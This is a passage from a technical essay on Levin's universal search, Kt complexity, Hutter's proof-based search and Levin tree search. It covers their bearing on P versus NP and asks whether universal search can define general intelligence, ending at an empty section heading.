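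On a reference machine that needs ten more bits for the same program, the limit is about a thousand times as high. Any single problem becomes easy on a machine with a built-in instruction for solving it, but that machine needs a longer description and is no better at unrelated problems. A more promising way to get shorter programs is to reuse parts of earlier solutions.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", he writes, yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem, so he thinks we must have a built-in way of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. People also largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. This suggests to him that brains have a language that wastes very few bits, though he calls it just a feeling. The argument doesn't account for how much mathematicians learn before they prove anything important.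 Their success could come mainly from that knowledge rather than from the language they were born with.

Levin also asks a precise version of the question, using the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that connected points never share a color. Universal search gives an algorithm for this that no other algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor, even on a selected set of networks. Levin asks whether there is an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of networks, or whether someone can always find a tenfold improvement on some infinite set. The question was still open when he asked it. If such a nearly perfect algorithm exists, huge constants are a fault of this way of searching and not a necessary feature of every universal method.

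### Kt complexity

Universal search treats ten extra bits of program length as equivalent to about a thousand times as many steps. Levin combined the two costs in a single number, now known as Kt. If w is an answer to problem x, then

Kt(w | x) = the minimum of l(p) + log₂ t,

taken over all programs p that produce w when given x, where t is the number of steps p needs. For search problems, t includes the time to check the answer. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, gave this definition in 1984 with natural logarithms, which only changes the units.

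The base-2 logarithm of the earlier bound, 4 · 2^l(p) · t steps, is l(p) + log₂ t + 2. So if k is the lowest Kt of any acceptable answer, universal search takes fewer than 2^(k + 2) steps, and k is the logarithm of that limit minus 2. An answer that a 20-bit program produces in 1,000 steps has a Kt of at most 30, and one that a 100-bit program produces in the same number of steps has a Kt of at most 110.

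Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because it counts running time as well as length. Only finitely many programs are short enough to improve on a given total, and each must do so within a certain number of steps. A computer can run them all for that long and see which ones succeed, although this takes about as much computation as the search itself.

A short answer can have a higher Kt than a long one. Suppose the answer to one problem is a million digits that repeat 01, which a 30-bit program can print in about a million steps. This answer has a Kt of at most 50. A patternless answer of 200 bits has a Kt of at least about 200, so universal search would reach the million digits roughly 2^150 times sooner. Similarly, Levin points out that a short proof may be much harder to find than a longer one.

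Kt also applies to a single instance, so it makes sense to ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Theories of computing time usually describe how the time grows across a family of instances, such as all theorems with proofs of a certain length. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) bases a scale of test difficulty on a similar measure of search effort.

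### Problems without a quick verifier

Universal search is inefficient if checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ operations, and a method discovered by Volker Strassen takes a constant times n^2.81. Hutter knew of no way to check a proposed product faster than Strassen's method could compute it, and universal search would have to do a huge number of such checks.

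He therefore designed an algorithm that looks for proofs about programs instead of checking their outputs. It starts with an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program p always meets the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps on every input x, it adds p and the formula for t_p to a list.
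- The second also gets 10% of the time. It calculates the time limits on the list for the actual input, and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
- The third gets 80% of the time. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again and runs the best one so far for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

The answer needs no checking, because the proof covers every input. For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

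5 · t_p(x) + d · (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process. Once it is running p, or a program with an even lower limit, it needs a run of more than t_p(x) steps. Since the runs double in length, the first one that is long enough has at most 2 · t_p(x) steps, and all the runs together have at most 4 · t_p(x). The process has only 80% of the time, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5.

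Suppose there is a way to multiply tables in n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, but nobody has discovered either. For very large tables, Hutter's algorithm would take only about five times as long as this method. The factor 2^l(p) disappears from the main term because the computer spends most of its time on one program instead of dividing it among millions.

But the additive term c is enormous. If the proof is L bits long, c is at least 40 · 2^(L + 1) times the number of steps needed to check a proof of that length. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, c would be more than 10³⁰² steps. These steps would be needed only once, even for many inputs, because the first process can keep its list, but nobody could ever finish them.

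Chedid proposes a variation that is supposed to avoid the large additive term. Its running time is a constant times L² · t_p(x). However, the derivation assumes that the search can stop before its time budget exceeds t_p(x). For each proof of length L, the variation writes a number of characters equal to only 2^(−L) of its budget, so it can't complete the proof until the budget is at least L · 2^L. For small inputs, this is far more than t_p(x), so the variation doesn't avoid the time needed to find the proof.

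Hutter's guarantee also applies only to programs that somebody could prove correct and fast. The restriction is necessary, because Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. If a program is provably correct but there is no quick way to calculate a limit on its running time, the guarantee again includes a huge multiplicative factor. The formal system also can't prove that Hutter's own algorithm is correct, because such a proof would show that the system is consistent, and Gödel proved that consistent systems of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

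Neither algorithm helps with a problem that nobody can specify. McCarthy remarked that many worthwhile problems aren't well-defined in his sense. Some have more or less satisfactory answers, but we can't tell in a reasonable time whether a better one exists.

### The connection with P versus NP

Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity that uses this example, says that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group of 300.

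P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length n is at most a fixed power of n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A polynomial-time method for any problem like the one about friends would give one for every problem in NP.

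A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is satisfiable because it is true when A and C are true and B is false. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments of true and false, but checking one of them is quick.

If P = NP, some program can determine in polynomial time whether a formula is satisfiable. A second program can use the first to find a satisfying assignment. It checks whether the formula is still satisfiable when A is true. If so, it sets A to true, and otherwise it sets A to false. It then does the same for B and each remaining variable. With n variables, it runs the first program n times, so the whole process takes polynomial time.

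If this second program is called p, universal search takes at most 4 · 2^l(p) times as long as p does, including the check. Since 2^l(p) is a constant, universal search also finds an assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, even if nobody has discovered p or proved that P = NP. So if P = NP, people have had a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiable formulas since Levin found universal search, without knowing that it runs in polynomial time. It could still be useless in practice, because p might be thousands of bits long.

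The implication also holds in the other direction. If universal search finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula within some polynomial number of steps, a program can run it for that many steps and answer "unsatisfiable" if the search hasn't stopped. This would solve satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Therefore, P equals NP if and only if universal search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas.

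Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, but in December 2026 the question is still open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations made up of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The 3 December post on Computational Complexity calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm that always finds a satisfying assignment when one exists, including universal search, takes more than polynomial time on some satisfiable formulas.

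## Whether universal search can define generality

Universal search suggests a way to define "general" without referring to people or jobs. A system is general if, for every problem with a verifier, it finds an answer at most a constant factor slower than the best program for that problem. Achille and Soatto define a "universal solver" in almost the same way.

### What the definition requires

More exactly, for every problem and every program p that solves it, there must be a number c such that the system takes at most c times as long as p on every instance. The number c can depend on p but not on the instance. For universal search, c is 4 · 2^l(p).

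If c had to be the same for all programs, no system could meet the definition. Suppose a problem has a single answer of n bits, and a system can learn about it only by proposing answers and checking whether each is correct. For each of the 2ⁿ possible answers, there is a program that prints it in roughly n steps. The system would therefore have to find any of them in about c · n steps, so it could propose at most about c · n answers. For any fixed c, 2ⁿ exceeds c · n once n is large enough, so the system could not try every possible answer in time.

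The definition has the advantage of being exact, so people can prove that a system meets it, and nobody has to draw up a list of tasks first. Unlike Turing-completeness, it also requires a system to find the right program itself. Achille and Soatto show that every universal solver must also be a universal computer, because one of the problems it has to solve is working out what a given machine outputs on a given input.

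Ruthenis's argument for a threshold needed a theorem about planning to match Turing's theorem about computation. The universal search definition comes close to providing one for problems with a verifier. A system either meets the definition or doesn't, and any two systems that meet it differ in speed by at most a constant factor on each problem.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem allows it

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out a system that is nearly as good as every specialist, because the theorem and the definition measure different things.

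The theorem measures a method by how many inputs it tries, leaving out the computation between tries. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the tries often use most of the resources, as in drug design, where each one is an experiment. The theorem also assumes that the method has no information about the function except the values it has already seen. The definition, by contrast, counts every step of computation and lets programs read the problem.

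A program can often solve a problem in far fewer steps if it can read the problem instead of only testing candidate answers. To find a factor of 8,633, a method that tests 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is told only whether each one is a factor, needs 88 tries to reach 89. A program that reads the number can round its square root up to 93 and calculate that 93² − 8,633 = 16, which is 4². So 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97.

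Some problems offer no clues to their solution. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 2²⁰ boxes, or about a million. Any method that never opens the same box twice needs about 524,000 tries on average. Yet for each box there is a program that outputs its location immediately, and universal search is only a constant factor slower than that program. These facts are consistent because at least half of the programs must be 20 bits or longer, and for those programs the constant is at least four million, which allows more than enough time to open every box. The definition is compatible with the theorem because it allows such large constants, not because universal search does any better on average.

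Favoring simpler problems doesn't help search much. The box problem is simple, since a short description and 20 bits specify which box has the prize. Everitt and colleagues prove that even when simpler functions get more weight, the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The proportion could be extremely small, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. But it means a problem can be easy to describe and still hard to search. Universal search is fast only if a short program finds the answer quickly.

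### A few dozen lines of code

A programmer can write universal search in a few dozen lines. If meeting the definition were enough for AGI, AGI would have existed on paper since the 1970s. In a 2026 talk announcement, Soatto described this kind of problem-solving as requiring "no insight — only exhaustive search". Wang observes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that people don't usually call it intelligent to try every possibility, even when this solves the problem perfectly.

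Universal search is simple, but so are some universal computers. Rule 110 has only eight entries in its table, and nobody thinks this makes universality an empty idea. But a universal computer is useful as soon as somebody loads a program, and people already have plenty of programs. A universal solver is supposed to find the programs itself, and universal search can find only very short ones in any reasonable time.

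A system can also become general by this definition without getting noticeably better at anything. For example, a chess program could spend 1% of its time running universal search on any other problem its user types in. This makes the search a hundred times slower, but that is only a constant factor, so the combined program still meets the definition. In practice, it can still only play chess.

A system that has solved every problem anyone has ever given it still isn't general under this definition if there is one type of problem on which it falls further and further behind the best program as the instances get larger. The definition can therefore exclude a system that is useful for almost everything, even though it can include one that has almost no practical use.

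### Constants beyond any computer

If each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had run a billion steps per second since the universe began, together they would have completed about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ steps. With that many steps, universal search is guaranteed to find a successful program that needs 1,000 steps only if the program is no longer than about 340 bits, or 42 characters of ordinary text.

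Hutter's algorithm avoids the large factor, but only by adding a fixed amount of computing time that is just as impractical. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) writes that the speed guarantees of both algorithms may be viewed as "academic exercises", which show that a result can be irrelevant in practice if it ignores constants.

Legg and Hutter might not be troubled by this, because they think adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right, but the rat in their example presumably answers about as quickly as a human does. If it needed a billion years for each puzzle, nobody would say it had human-level abilities.

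Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. Universal search, for example, can solve any problem that has a checkable answer if it has unlimited time, but in a day it does much worse than an ordinary programmer on nearly everything.

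### The choice of reference machine

The constants also depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine multiplies each constant by a fixed amount, which doesn't affect whether universal search meets the definition but can completely change which problems it solves in a reasonable time.

In Schmidhuber's description, the search begins with a probability P(p) for each program p, gives p that share of the time, and is slower than p by a factor of roughly 1/P(p). The probabilities can be based on program length, but a search that gave 99.9% of the probability to chess programs and spread the rest over all other programs would also meet the definition. These probabilities are the search's inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that some bias is necessary, and any bias that gives every program a nonzero probability meets the definition.

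An obvious reply is to allow only natural reference machines, which have a few simple instructions and nothing made for a particular problem. Lattimore and Hutter expect the choice among natural machines to make little difference for learning problems with more than a thousand inputs. But in universal search, even a few extra bits of program length matter a great deal. There is also no agreed test of which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence has a similar weakness. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted.

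### The hundredth problem

Plain universal search doesn't learn from the problems it solves. Suppose you have a hundred problems of the same type, and a single 40-bit program solves each of them in 1,000 steps. On a computer that runs a billion steps per second, the search can take up to 26 days to solve the first problem. It then starts from scratch on the second, so all hundred can take seven years. If the computer had saved the successful program, it could have solved the other 99 problems in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

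Wang writes that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", as animals do in their instincts. Universal search also has a fixed ability, though a very broad one. Hassabis takes "general" to mean general learning, so he would probably not call universal search general either.

A programmer can fix this by making the search save the programs that work and give them more time in later searches. The improved search still meets the definition if every other program keeps some share of the time, but the original search met it too. A system's ability to learn therefore doesn't affect whether it counts as general under this definition, even if learning shortens a search from seven years to 26 days.

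### Tasks without a verifier

Universal search tries answers until it finds a right one, so it works only if a program can check each answer and wrong answers do no harm. Negotiating a treaty meets neither condition, because no program can check whether a proposed treaty will keep the peace, and a bad proposal may end the talks.

Schmidhuber gives an example of a task that requires more than search. An agent may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2ⁿ, but the agent doesn't know this. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials, with 900 francs to the right box's 512 in the ninth. After nine trials, a search for the strategy that would have earned the most so far will find "always open the left box". This is a mistake in trial 10, when the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box contains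 1,024.

A good learner would notice that the amount in the right box keeps doubling, and would switch in time. But to notice this, it has to open the right box a few times while the left one is still better. If it opens the right box in the first three trials, it gets 14 francs instead of 600, and doesn't make up the loss until trial 11. The learner therefore has to decide whether the information is worth the money. Universal search involves no such decision, because a wrong answer only uses up computing time.

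The definition could still cover much intellectual work. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, argued that most problems in science and mathematics ask either for an input that gives a desired output, as McCarthy's do, or for the best answer someone can find in a limited time (cited in Wolff, *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, 2015). But the second type also needs a program that can score the answers. An engineer can write one that scores a bridge for weight and strength, while nobody knows how to write a reliable one for novels.

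Wolff doubts that well-defined problems can capture the subtlety of human intelligence. Achille and Soatto call their focus on checkable problems "admittedly narrow" and acknowledge that in most real tasks a system must also learn from data. They hope their main ideas will apply to those tasks too. For now, universal search can at best define generality at checkable problems.

### Whether people would qualify

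Wang argues that a definition of intelligence is unacceptable if a normal human being doesn't meet it, because the concept began as a description of people. Whether people meet the universal search definition depends on how much time and paper they have. Someone with unlimited amounts of both and a copy of Levin's algorithm could carry it out by hand, but this only requires following instructions, as Turing's clerk does. With an ordinary lifetime and a finite supply of paper, nobody meets the definition, and no real machine does either.

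It is unclear whether people with unlimited time and paper, but no copy of the algorithm, would meet this definition. They would have to keep every possible program under consideration and never give up on any of them. Achille and Soatto note that people combine partial calculations with observations and shortcuts, and go back when they get stuck, rather than blindly guessing an algorithm and running it. This is much faster on the problems people usually face, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. If Hamming was right that there may be thoughts we can't think, some useful programs might never occur to anyone.

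So people using their own methods may well fail the definition, while the chess program with universal search in the background would pass. LeCun could take the human failure as further evidence that humans aren't general. But it is hard to believe that the chess program is more general than a person in any sense that matters, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the definition is flawed.

Wolff's broadest criticism is that theories based on universal search risk being too simple and too general to explain much. Wolff was promoting a rival theory, but the criticism is fair if someone offers universal search as an account of how people think. When a person solves a puzzle quickly, a supporter can say that the solution has a short program in that person's mental language, or a long one if the person is slow. Unless we can measure program lengths in that language some other way, no observation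 could count against the theory.

The writer Gwern Branwen's view is open to the same objection. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen says that all intelligence is "search over Turing machines", and that this search produces a huge number of learned special cases, with no master algorithm. As evidence, Branwen mentions that people can usually take a large network and extract a small one that does a particular task equally well. But we would expect this on any theory in which a network learns many separate skills, whether or not it learns them by searching over programs.

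Wolff also objects that universal search aims at theoretically ideal solutions, when AI usually needs reasonably good ones. This criticism is less convincing, because universal search stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, and whoever writes the verifier can set the standard as low as they like.

### Wang's alternative

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It must work in real time, since new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. It must also be open, accepting any task expressed in a form it can read, even one it does not know how to do.

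Plain universal search doesn't meet these conditions. It relies on being given a verifier and enough time, and it doesn't adapt. Wang's definition therefore excludes it for much the same reasons that people hesitate to call it intelligent. Humans clearly qualify, since they constantly have to act without enough knowledge or time to think.

However, Wang says that adaptation refers to the attempt, not the result. A system that adjusts its behavior sensibly based on its experience is adapting, even if the future is so different that the adjustment makes things worse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such definitions, also describes Wang's definition as concerned with effort more than outcome. Judging the attempt is a reasonable way to treat bad luck, but it leaves out how much a system gets done. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests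 giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would also be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

Openness is a kind of generality, but it concerns which tasks a system accepts, not which it can do. A person who sincerely attempts every request is open in this sense, even if few of the attempts succeed. Universal search has almost the opposite problem, because it is guaranteed to solve every checkable problem that has an answer, but with no useful limit on how long that takes.

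### What happens with a time limit

The natural repair is to limit the time, for example by requiring that the constant never exceed a fixed number such as a billion. The case of the n-bit answers shows that no system can do this for programs of every length, so the requirement can only cover programs up to a certain length. For universal search, that length is 27 bits if the constant is at most a billion and 37 bits if it is at most a trillion.

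Schmidhuber proposes a more flexible version. A search with T steps in total is "bias-optimal" if it solves every problem for which some program p can find and check an answer within its full share of the time, P(p) · T steps. The search is "n-bias-optimal" if this is guaranteed only when p finishes within 1/n of that share. Universal search as described earlier is 4-bias-optimal, because its constant is 4 · 2^l(p).

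The table shows how long a program can run in a bias-optimal search if its probability is 2^(−l(p)) and the computer runs a billion steps per second.

| Total time | 20-bit program | 30-bit program | 40-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 82 million steps | 80,000 steps | 79 steps |
| One year | 30 billion steps | 29 million steps | 29,000 steps |
| A hundred years | 3 trillion steps | 2.9 billion steps | 2.9 million steps |

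This version doesn't hide enormous constants, and anyone can calculate from it what a search will achieve by a deadline. But a bias-optimal search need not be general. It makes the best use of its time given its bias, so a search biased toward chess programs can be bias-optimal and still solve very little else before time runs out.

We would have to judge how general a search is by the range of problems it solves within the time limit, and that range is a matter of degree. Doubling the time lets the search reach programs that are one bit longer, or lets each program run for twice as long. No point in the table separates narrow systems from general ones. Someone could draw a line at what a particular computer can do in a year, but the line would have to move whenever engineers built a faster one.

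Other definitions that include resources also make intelligence a matter of degree. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction and control across a range of environments. A huge random table isn't intelligent by that definition, however much it contains, but systems with useful structure can have different amounts of it. Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing power. For Branwen, being more intelligent just means having the computing power to search over more Turing machines for longer.

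A time limit also makes the reference machine much more important. Without one, universal search meets the definition on every universal machine. With a limit of one day, the search can find a program that needs 50,000 steps if it takes 30 bits to write, but not if it takes 31. Two searches that use different machines may each solve problems the other can't, so we would again have to decide how much each problem counts before calling one search more general.

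## How learning shortens the search

When time is limited, the reference machine largely determines which problems universal search can solve, because the machine determines which programs are short. But the search could change the machine's programming language after each solved problem, giving shorter codes to whatever had been useful, and so get faster with experience.

### Solomonoff's shorter codes

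Solomonoff developed this idea in the 1980s. In a paper from the middle of that decade that went online much later, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (2013) compares searching to gambling. Every bet in a gambling house has the same big prize, but the bets differ in price and in the chance of winning. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, and another costs $1 and wins one time in five. If you take the $10 bet first and the $1 bet only if you lose, you spend $10.50 on average. In the opposite order, you spend $9. The cheapest order always starts with the bet that offers the best chance of winning per dollar.

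A search should try programs in order of t/p, starting with the lowest, where t is the time it takes to run a program and check its answer, and p is the probability that the program solves the problem. Levin's algorithm does roughly this, with probabilities that depend only on program length. Solomonoff wanted the probabilities to reflect everything the searcher knows. He calculated that if they do, the search takes at most about twice as long as the fastest possible method. He warned readers not to conclude that he had solved most of AI, because somebody still has to turn the knowledge into probabilities.

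In one of his examples, a machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and searches for a program that computes the last number from the three items before the colon. It has seven symbols, three for those items and four for arithmetic operations. The correct program is "first item, second item, add". At first its probability is 1/7³, or 1 in 343, which is 8.4 bits. After many such lines, the machine learns that successful programs nearly always begin with "first item, second item". Only the operation is still uncertain, which leaves 2.8 bits. Once it also learns that the third item indicates the operation, hardly any bits remain, and the correct program is almost always the first one it tries.

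Learning can save far more time when the program is longer. Universal search could take 8 × 10¹⁶ years to find the 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. Suppose this program consists of three routines that also appeared in earlier solutions, and that the machine has stored 1,024 such routines. Ten bits are enough to identify each routine, so the whole program takes 30 bits. The search then needs at most about 2⁴¹ steps, or 37 minutes. Shortening the program by one bit halves the search time, so shortening it by 70 bits divides the time by about 10²¹.

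Shorter codes for some programs mean longer codes for others, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But if the computer spends half its time searching with the old language and half with the new one, no program takes more than twice as long to find as before.

To build up such a language, Solomonoff proposed that the machine spend about as long compressing each solution as it spent finding it. Compressing means looking for a single description of the old knowledge and the new solution that is shorter than two separate descriptions. He compared this to Kepler's laws, which summarize Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Newton could find his laws much more easily from Kepler's than from the raw observations. Looking for good compressions is a difficult search, and Solomonoff expected a person to do it until the machine had enough experience.

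The order of the problems also matters. *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, on Solomonoff's website, describes a "Baby Machine" that starts with very simple problems and uses their solutions to guide its search on harder ones. Suppose a hard problem needs a 60-bit program, and half of that program is the 30-bit solution to an easier problem. If each program runs for 1,000 steps, finding the two halves separately takes a little over an hour, while searching for all 60 bits at once could take 75,000 years. However, somebody has to think of the easier problem. In the mid-1980s, Solomonoff had also programmed very little of the system beyond a method for compressing text.

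### Two systems that reused their solutions

Later researchers did build systems of this kind. Schmidhuber describes one called adaptive Levin search, which works in three steps:

1. Run Levin's search until some program solves the current problem.
2. Raise that program's probability and lower the others, so that the total stays the same.
3. Use the new probabilities for the next problem.

Suppose the second step moves the program's probability a tenth of the way to 1. The probability of a 40-bit program then rises from about one in a trillion to about one in ten. Every other program keeps 90% of its probability, so finding any one of them takes about 11% longer. A restricted version of this method solved tasks in which an agent could see only part of its surroundings and standard learning methods had failed. But the programmer chooses the rule for changing the probabilities, and nothing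 guarantees that the rule makes good use of experience. In a 2004 paper, Schmidhuber wrote that a learner may also have to improve how it uses earlier solutions.

That paper is about his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which treats learning how to search as part of the same search. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a set of basic instructions and a starting probability for each.
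2. The system builds programs one instruction at a time and runs them as it builds them. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions.
3. If an unfinished program uses more than its share of the time, the system undoes its effects and tries a different instruction.
4. When a program solves the current task, the system stores it permanently. Later programs can run it, or copy it and edit the copy.
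5. For the next task, the system gives half its time to continuations of the latest successful program. It spends the other half looking for a completely new program that solves all the tasks so far.

A program can also contain instructions that change the probabilities of later instructions. If an early part of a program makes useful instructions more likely, the system finds the rest of the program sooner.

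Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks, the shortest solution has 2ᵏ − 1 moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion. A search through sequences of moves would be hopeless, but a short program can produce the solution by calling itself. To move k disks, it moves the top k − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the k − 1 disks onto it.

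He first gave the system an easier task with a similar structure: writing k 1s followed by k 2s. A program can do this by writing a 1, doing the same task for k − 1, and writing a 2. After about seven hours on an ordinary personal computer, OOPS found a program that worked for every k. It then used parts of this program to change its own search, and within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi. The program solved every case up to 30 disks and would have worked for more. Other learning and planning systems of the time tended to fail with far fewer disks.

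The reuse was real, but Schmidhuber supplied much of the guidance. He chose an easier task with the right structure, and his programming language had built-in instructions for defining routines that call themselves. The experiment is evidence that a search can benefit from a good sequence of tasks, but it doesn't establish whether a machine could find such a sequence itself.

### A learned policy in place of program length

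Levin tree search (2018) looks for sequences of actions, such as moves in a puzzle. It replaces program length with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The policy is usually a neural network, so it can learn from experience without storing a library of programs.

The probability π of a position is the product of the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. If d is the number of those actions, the position has a cost of

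(d + 1)/π,

and the search always continues from the position with the lowest cost. This is Solomonoff's t/p again. The search examines at most (d + 1)/π positions before it reaches a solution with those values of d and π.

The proof resembles the coin-toss argument for prefix-free codes. Let c be the cost of the solution. Every position the search examines before reaching the solution costs at most c, so the number of positions on the path to that position is at most c times that position's probability. The probabilities of the positions at the ends of all the examined paths add up to at most 1, so the paths together contain at most c positions.

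For example, suppose the way out of a maze passes 20 junctions with two exits each. A policy that gives both exits the same probability guarantees a solution within 22 million positions, but this guarantee is worthless because the maze has only about 2 million. If the policy gives the correct exit a probability of 90% at every junction, the limit is 173 positions. Specifying each correct exit then takes about 0.15 bits instead of 1. But if the probability is only 0.1% at one of the junctions, the limit rises to about 155,000. If it is zero there, the search never finds the way out.

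The policy usually learns from its own successes. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026), the network starts with random weights and tries a large set of puzzles, searching a limited number of positions for each. It learns from the solutions it finds and tries again. If it solves nothing new, the program raises the limit. This is Solomonoff's training sequence without a person to choose the order, since the easiest puzzles are the ones the network solves first.

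Dividing a problem into parts can shorten the search further. A lock with a six-digit code may take a million tries, but if it clicks when the first three digits are right, 2,000 are enough. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) get a similar speedup by starting a separate search from every position and dividing the time among these searches according to weights. If the ordinary search takes T steps, their method takes only about q times the qth root of T in the best case, where q is the number of useful starting points. The method has to give those points enough weight, so it needs a way to recognize them, like the click in the lock.

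Tuero and colleagues tried several ways to do this automatically. One method gives more weight to positions in small, newly discovered regions, such as a room the player has just entered. Another gives more weight to positions that a neural network estimates to be near the goal. The table compares how ordinary Levin tree search and a combination of the two methods perform on new puzzles after training.

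| Puzzle | Positions examined, ordinary search | Positions examined, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds and reach the exit) | 195,451 | 93 |
| CraftWorld (gather materials and make tools) | 306,224 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 1,914 | 1,736 |
| Traveling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 |

The ordinary search solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash puzzles, while the combined method solved them all. Methods that ran out of training time generally did much worse, so some of these differences reflect how quickly each method learned. In Sokoban, the combined method had only a small advantage over the ordinary search, and an older method that uses only estimated distances did better than both. The older method searched 1,201 positions in Sokoban but needed 180,381 in the traveling salesman puzzle.

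Irrelevant detail can ruin learned guidance. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) tested this by adding increasing amounts of dirt to BoulderDash puzzles, which adds possible positions but is irrelevant to the task. A method that generates pictures of intermediate goals solved all 10,000 training puzzles with 20% dirt but only 11 with 30%. The combined method still solved nearly all of them with 50%.

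A language model can also serve as the policy, since it already gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) had small models propose up to three next steps of reasoning at a time, and used the models' probabilities to choose where to continue. They compared this method, Levin tree search, with a search that follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying another. On a set of logic problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 70% right with Levin tree search and 49% with the other search. On sorting five numbers, it got 47% right with both.

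These searches stopped at the first complete answer, right or wrong. The guarantee therefore limited the time needed to reach an answer, and whether it was correct depended only on the model's probabilities. The right step might also be missing from the three proposals, and searching further below them would not find it. Universal search avoids both problems because it has a verifier and never drops a program.

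### Language models as universal solvers

Achille and Soatto combine these ideas into a general theory of how learning helps a search with a verifier. They describe a language model as a system that moves randomly between states. Its state is everything the network has computed from the text so far, and each new token moves it to the next state. A chain of thought is one path through these states, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

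A measure of the time such a system needs has to account for both the length of a run and its chance of success. Suppose the task is to find a 40-bit password by trial and error. A program that tries every possibility needs up to 2⁴⁰ attempts. A random program could guess the first 10 bits and then try every possibility for the remaining 30. Each run is 1,024 times shorter, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so guessing saves no time overall. Achille and Soatto therefore define the "proper time" of a solution as the length of the path to it divided by the path's probability, taking the lowest value if several paths reach it. In this example, the proper time is about 2⁴⁰ for both programs.

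Proper time is essentially the cost in Levin tree search, so a computer can find the solution within about twice this time by searching the model's possible chains of thought. Letting the model write until it finishes may take much longer. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem in 1,000 tokens and a 1% chance of writing forever, its average time is infinite, but its proper time is only about 1,010 tokens. So a good solver needs both the model and a procedure that divides time among several attempts.

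A system can act as a universal solver by guessing a program and then running it. If it guesses program A with probability m(A), it takes at most C/m(A) times as long as A does, where C is the slowdown from simulating A. This is Levin's bound with the model's probability in place of 2 to the minus program length. The bound holds only if the system gives every program a nonzero probability and can run each one with a constant slowdown, which requires outside memory.

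### What training can save

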